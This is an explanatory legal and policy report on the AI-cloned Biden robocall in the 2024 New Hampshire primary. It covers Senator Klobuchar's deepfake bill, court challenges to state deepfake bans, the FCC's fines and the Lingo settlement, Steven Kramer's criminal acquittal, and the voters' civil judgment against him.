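Scanlan's remark about an impressionist also applies here. A voter who stays home because of a fake Biden loses their vote whether the voice came from software or an actor. The best reason for singling out AI is that good impressionists are scarce, while anyone can clone a voice in minutes, which is what worried Scanlan. That justifies special concern about AI, but it doesn't explain why the same lie should be lawful under the bill when a person performs it.

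Klobuchar also told the Senate that the bill had met no "serious pushback" because she and her colleagues had drafted it carefully. Later in the speech, she acknowledged that Republicans had blocked it.

### Reintroduction and a change of subject

Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons, Collins and Michael Bennet of Colorado reintroduced the deepfake ban on 31 March 2025 as the U.S. Senate's *S. 1213* (2025). It went to the Rules Committee, which McConnell chaired now that Republicans controlled the Senate. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows no action on the bill after its referral.

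That May, Klobuchar was the senior Democrat at another Judiciary subcommittee hearing on deepfakes. Her remarks and questions, in her office's *Klobuchar Opening Remarks and Questions at Judiciary Subcommittee on AI-Generated Deepfakes*, dealt with phone scams, musicians and the NO FAKES Act, a bill to protect people from unauthorized copies of their voice or likeness. She did not mention the robocall, and said AI's effect on democracy was "for a different day and in a different committee." She may have been respecting the committees' division of work, but the Biden call was no longer her standard example of what a voice clone could do. Instead, she described a family who had received a call from someone pretending to be their son in the Marines.

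Two days before the hearing, President Trump had signed a different deepfake bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Klobuchar wrote with Cruz. The law covers intimate images shared without consent, whether real or AI-generated, so it does not have the gap that an impressionist could exploit in the deepfake ban. However, lies about politicians raise harder First Amendment questions than intimate images do.

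Other Democrats have tried a different approach to election fakes. In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both of California, reintroduced the AI Ads Act, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026). The bill would extend the federal ban on fraudulently misrepresenting candidates to AI-generated material and to anyone who claims to act for a candidate. Trevor Potter had asked for a similar extension at Klobuchar's 2023 hearing.

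### State bans in court

States moved much faster than Congress. In April 2024 Klobuchar counted 11 states with laws on AI in elections, and that September she counted 19. By November 2026 there were 31, according to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026). She had presented these laws as proof that a ban could win support from both parties, and she was right about that, though it doesn't settle whether such bans are constitutional.

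In August 2025 Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, struck down California's AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Later that month he struck down AB 2839, which allowed lawsuits against people who shared deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who had made the Harris parody that Klobuchar described on the floor, was one of the plaintiffs in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections but ruled that AB 2839 was not the least restrictive way to serve it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

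California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* by HLLI, the legal group representing Kohls. A court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026.

Klobuchar's bill avoids some of AB 2839's weaknesses. It exempts parody instead of requiring labels on it, and it would let only the candidate sue, not almost anyone who received the material. But her bill is broader in one respect, because it has no time limit, while AB 2839 applied only from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it. A court could also reject her bill for the reason Mendez gave, that candidates can answer a fake with speech of their own.

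The law in Klobuchar's home state, Minnesota, has survived court challenges so far, though no court has upheld it on First Amendment grounds. It makes knowingly sharing a deepfake a crime within 90 days of an election or a party's nominating convention, if the intent is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In February 2026, a federal appeals court let the state keep enforcing the law, but only because the legislator who wanted it blocked had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In a separate suit by X, a judge rejected the company's claim that federal law protecting online platforms overrides the ban, but did not address the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

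Powers Gardner and Cleland think legislators should stop writing laws about AI and instead punish specific kinds of deception, such as impersonating a candidate or lying about how and when to vote. The same rule would then cover a robocall with a cloned voice and one with a hired actor. They note that the court in the California case suggested a narrow law against false statements about voting procedures might survive. They also consider a 2019 Texas law a better model than California's because it covers only fabricated videos in the last 30 days before an election. The Texas law has not faced a comparable challenge, and it would not have applied to the Biden call, which had no video.

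Their approach would suit the New Hampshire robocall better than Klobuchar's does. A law against deception about how to vote or who sent a message could apply to the call with much less risk to ordinary political speech. It would do less about the other fakes on her list. For example, the DeSantis campaign's images of Trump and Fauci were not about how to vote and were not presented as coming from Trump.

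Minnesotans elected Klobuchar governor on 3 November 2026, and she will take office on 4 January 2027, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota's next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). The current Congress ends the day before her inauguration. S. 1213 will expire then unless Congress passes it first, and Klobuchar will not be in the Senate to rewrite it. Either she or the outgoing governor, Tim Walz, will appoint a temporary Senate successor, depending on when she resigns. Steve Simon, the secretary of state who testified at her 2023 hearing, is a possible choice.

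## Fines, the criminal trial and the voters' lawsuit, May 2024 to 2026

On 23 May 2024, eight days after Klobuchar's committee approved her bills, the FCC proposed fines against Kramer and Lingo Telecom, and New Hampshire announced criminal charges against Kramer. The League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, was already suing Kramer in federal court. None of these cases depended on a law about AI.

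### The FCC's fine against Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer over the phone number he displayed. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 makes it unlawful to cause a caller ID service to knowingly transmit misleading or inaccurate information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value." A violation does not depend on the content of the call, so the fine did not rest on the February ruling about AI voices. However, the FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of Kramer's intent and as a reason for a larger fine.

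Intent was the main issue because the Act does not ban all spoofing. To decide whether Kramer meant to defraud anyone, the FCC started from the traditional definition of fraud, in which a person knowingly makes a false statement about something important, intending to deceive, and the victim acts on it. The FCC did not require that a victim act on the statement, since the Act punishes the intent whether or not the deception succeeds. It found three false statements in the calls: that Biden had recorded the message, that voting in the primary would use up a person's vote for November, and that calling Sullivan's number would get people off the list.

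Ari Cohn objected in 2023 that Klobuchar's deepfake ban did not require anyone to have relied on the deception or been harmed by it, as fraud law usually does. The spoofing law, as the FCC reads it, does not require a victim who believed the lie either. But it covers only false caller ID information, which is much easier to define than a deceptive political message.

The FCC also found that Kramer meant to harm both the voters and Sullivan. He told investigators he had used her number because he knew she "would blow it up," and had picked her partly for her media contacts. This fits his story that he wanted publicity, but his plan still meant that confused strangers would call a woman who had nothing to do with the message, and the FCC has long counted unwanted callbacks as harm.

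The law allowed a fine of up to $14,067 for each spoofed call. The FCC started at $1,000 per call, the figure it had used in earlier mass-spoofing cases, and doubled it because it considered Kramer's conduct intentional, egregious and harmful. It applied the $2,000 rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, for a total of $6 million. At the same rate, the fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19 million.

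Kramer confirmed by email that he had received notice of the proposed fine, but he never contested it. The commission adopted an order imposing the full amount on 26 September 2024 and released it four days later. "We will find you and you will pay," Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel wrote in a statement addressed to anyone planning similar calls.

Commissioner Nathan Simington, a Republican, dissented without attaching an explanation. He had approved the proposed fine in May, according to the FCC's announcement (2024). Between the two votes, the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud without a jury trial. In response, Simington vowed to oppose all fines until the FCC determined the limits of its power, as Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid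 Fine Opposition* (2024) reports. He made the vow in a case about advertising during children's television, where he called himself "obligated to dissent," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024). He therefore probably objected to the FCC's procedure in Kramer's case, not to its findings about the calls.

### The settlement with Lingo Telecom

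The FCC proposed a separate $2 million fine against Lingo for breaching its duty to authenticate caller ID information, because Lingo had given the spoofed calls the highest grade. That grade made other carriers less likely to notice the spoofing, though a lower one would not have stopped the calls by itself.

Simington wrote in his *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* (2024) that the matter touched on election deepfakes but was "fundamentally" about the FCC's oversight of call authentication. He was right about the legal issue, because Lingo would have broken the same rule if the message had advertised car insurance.

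The FCC had already used a stronger threat than a fine. When it ordered Lingo on 6 February to stop carrying illegal robocalls, it told other carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if the company did not deal with the problem within 48 hours. That would have threatened Lingo's business, which depended on connecting its customers' calls.

Lingo settled for $1 million on 21 August 2024. It also agreed to check more thoroughly who its customers were and which companies were sending it calls, and to follow strict authentication procedures.

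### New Hampshire's prosecution

Attorney General John Formella charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. The charges involved 13 people who had received the call, with one count of each kind per person. Five lived in Rockingham County, three in Belknap, three in Grafton and two in Merrimack, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024).

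The voter suppression law forbids knowingly trying to prevent or deter someone from voting through deceptive or misleading information. Prosecutors did not have to show that anybody stayed home. The impersonation law applies to a person who places a phone call and falsely claims during it to be a candidate for office. This law was harder to apply to Kramer because he had neither dialed the numbers nor spoken the words. Prosecutors alleged that he was legally responsible for what others had done for him.

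By the time of the trial, the 26 charges had fallen to 22, with 11 of each kind. The missing four were probably those involving the two recipients in Merrimack County. The September 2024 docket in Belknap Superior Court's *State v. Steven Kramer* (2024) lists several related cases as consolidated with the Belknap case, but lists the two that match these recipients only as cross-references. It does not show what later happened to the four charges.

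Kramer's trial opened in Laconia in June 2025. He admitted organizing the calls but disputed that they were a crime. His lawyer, Thomas Reid, argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll, not a real election. He cited the Democratic National Committee's decision to move New Hampshire from its early place in the calendar and its initial threat not to seat the state's convention delegates. Reid called the robocall Kramer's "opinion and commentary" on the party's decision.

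Prosecutors tried to keep this argument out of the trial. Judge Elizabeth Leonard allowed it because the party's actions, and Kramer's understanding of them, were relevant to his motive and intent, according to Ramer's *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*. But she accepted as fact that the state had held its presidential primary as the law defines it. The court told jurors this, but they did not have to agree.

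Reid also denied that the call told people not to vote. The first half-dozen prosecution witnesses disagreed. "How else would one take it?" asked Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call. Reid contested the impersonation charges by arguing that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. The first point seems weak because the voice and catchphrase were chosen to identify Biden, but the second had some factual support because Biden's name was not on the ballot.

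Prosecutors argued that Kramer's secrecy showed he knew he was doing wrong. He had paid Carpenter through his father's account and invented a client's name when he emailed one of the companies involved. He contacted the authorities only after Carpenter had named him and investigators had begun to trace the calls.

Kramer testified that he had no regrets and was "positive" he had done nothing illegal. He called the robocall "my one good deed this year." Sullivan told jurors that Kramer had phoned her months afterward and said he used her number because he knew she would alert the police and the press. She did not believe his account of his motive and said, "He tried to suppress the vote," according to the Associated Press' *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

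On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. He had faced up to seven years in prison for each felony and a year in jail for each misdemeanor. In *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Ramer writes that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense about the straw poll and the impersonation charges. That is plausible, but an acquittal shows only that the state did not prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Some jurors may have believed that Kramer wanted to give a warning, or doubted that he meant to keep people from voting.

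David Scanlan had told Klobuchar and her colleagues in April 2024 that any gaps in the criminal law would probably not be known until this prosecution was over. The verdict did not make clear whether there were any. If jurors thought that Biden was not legally a candidate, New Hampshire could close that gap by rewriting its impersonation law, without mentioning AI. Klobuchar's bill would avoid that problem, but Kramer could still have used the straw-poll argument to deny that he intended to influence an election. If Biden had sued under the bill, he would have needed less proof than the prosecutors did, but the acquittal suggests that his case would have been harder to win than the robocall's script alone implies.

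### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters of the United States, its New Hampshire branch and three voters (Nancy Marashio, James Fieseher and Patricia Gingrich) sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life Corporation and Lingo. All three voters had received the call on their home landlines, realized it was fake and voted anyway. The plaintiffs relied on the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the TCPA and two New Hampshire laws on political calls.

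The most ambitious claim was under Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting, or attempting to do so. Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that the call was at most misinformation and had harmed none of the plaintiffs. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), Judge Steven McAuliffe refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that a threat need not involve violence and that the law covers attempts, even "clumsy and unsuccessful" ones.

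McAuliffe relied partly on earlier decisions about the Wohl and Burkman robocalls, which had threatened legal, economic and physical consequences for voting by mail. He found two threats in the Biden message: that people who voted in the primary could lose their vote in November, and that voting in the primary would help Trump. The first is reasonably close to the earlier threats because it warns voters about losing a right. The second is much weaker, since campaigns constantly tell people that voting a certain way will help the other side.

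The companies argued that the TCPA does not require consent for political calls to landlines, but McAuliffe let the TCPA claim proceed as well. He also held that a company that did not "initiate" a call may still be liable through its relationship with the one that did.

The state-law claims fit the facts best. One New Hampshire law requires a prerecorded political message to identify who is behind it and who paid for it. The other forbids knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from. Kramer's message gave none of the required information, and he used Biden's voice and Sullivan's number to disguise its origin.

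The plaintiffs agreed to dismiss their claims against Lingo in March 2025. Voice Broadcasting and Life settled in May through the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025). They acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" in violation of the Voting Rights Act and agreed to change how they handle campaigns. The judgment did not require them to pay damages, and each side covered its own legal costs.

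The companies must now get a signed statement for each caller ID number and check that the statement comes from the client using the number. An employee must also listen to the recording before any calls go out. If the employee finds spoofing or intimidation, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client's future business and alert the authorities. Unlike a fine or a lawsuit, this check happens before the calls, and it could have stopped Kramer's because a careful reviewer would have had good reason to question both the recording and the number. But the settlement binds only these two companies, so another consultant could avoid the check by hiring a different one.

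### The default judgment against Kramer

Kramer did not defend the lawsuit. The court entered a default against him in August 2024, after the plaintiffs described his apparent efforts to avoid being served. He missed a hearing in September 2025, and the following month Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended ruling against him on all four claims (*Report and Recommendation*, 2025).

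She calculated damages of $2,500 for each voter: $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. She then tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, and cited the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence of this. His acquittal did not prevent the award because the civil claims relied on different laws and the plaintiffs had to show only that their case was more likely true than not.

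The League had also asked for an order telling Kramer to obey the relevant laws. Saint-Marc considered that too vague and recommended a list of specific nationwide prohibitions. The list includes bans on commissioning automated election calls that use a manipulated recording to make someone appear to say something they did not say, without that person's consent, and on falsifying the caller ID on election calls. The recommended wording does not mention AI.

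On 21 November 2025 the court ordered Kramer to pay the three voters $22,500 in total and banned him from repeating the conduct nationwide, according to Insurance Journal. Caren Short, the League's director of legal and research, called the decision a "critical precedent" against the use of AI as a weapon in elections. That overstates its importance, because Kramer defaulted, which conceded the facts in the complaint and meant that nobody argued his side. Courts also disagree about whether private citizens can sue under Section 11(b), and Saint-Marc assumed they could without deciding the question. McAuliffe's earlier ruling is more useful to future plaintiffs because the companies had contested the claims, although he decided only that those claims were plausible enough to continue.

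Kramer said he would not pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email. But the court had entered the default about ten months before the acquittal. Courtney Hostetler of Free Speech for People, a group that helped represent the plaintiffs, said they would consider further action if he did not pay.

### The unpaid FCC fine and the Supreme Court

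Kramer told the Associated Press during his trial that he would not pay the $6 million fine, and he still refused after the civil judgment. A Supreme Court decision has since made his position stronger than Rosenworcel's warning suggested.

AT&T and Verizon had challenged FCC fines of more than $100 million over their handling of customers' location data, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). They argued that the agency's procedure denied them a jury trial. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, reasoning that the fines are not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a person who refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins. In that suit, the defendant can have a jury, and the court does not defer to the FCC's conclusions. Meanwhile, the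 fine earns no interest, and the FCC cannot hold it against the person in other proceedings.

The decision settled the constitutional doubt behind Simington's vow, but it also confirmed that Kramer could ignore the order without a further penalty. A political consultant has far fewer reasons than a large phone company to stay on good terms with the regulator. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), calls the Justice Department's choice to sue the "practical gateway to enforcement" when someone contests a fine. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so its deadline in Kramer's case is September 2029.

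If it sues, it should have an easier case than New Hampshire's prosecutors did. It would need less proof, and the spoofing law applies whether or not the primary was a real election or Biden was a candidate. Kramer has admitted that he chose Sullivan's number deliberately, and the calls she received could show that he intended harm even if jurors accepted his story about AI. For now, the voters have a firmer claim to their $22,500, because a court has already ordered him to pay it.

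Klobuchar mentioned the New Hampshire investigation on the Senate floor in July 2024, about ten weeks after Formella announced the charges. Ramer's report on the acquittal and NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* quote Formella but not Klobuchar. Insurance Journal's account of the civil judgment does not quote her either.
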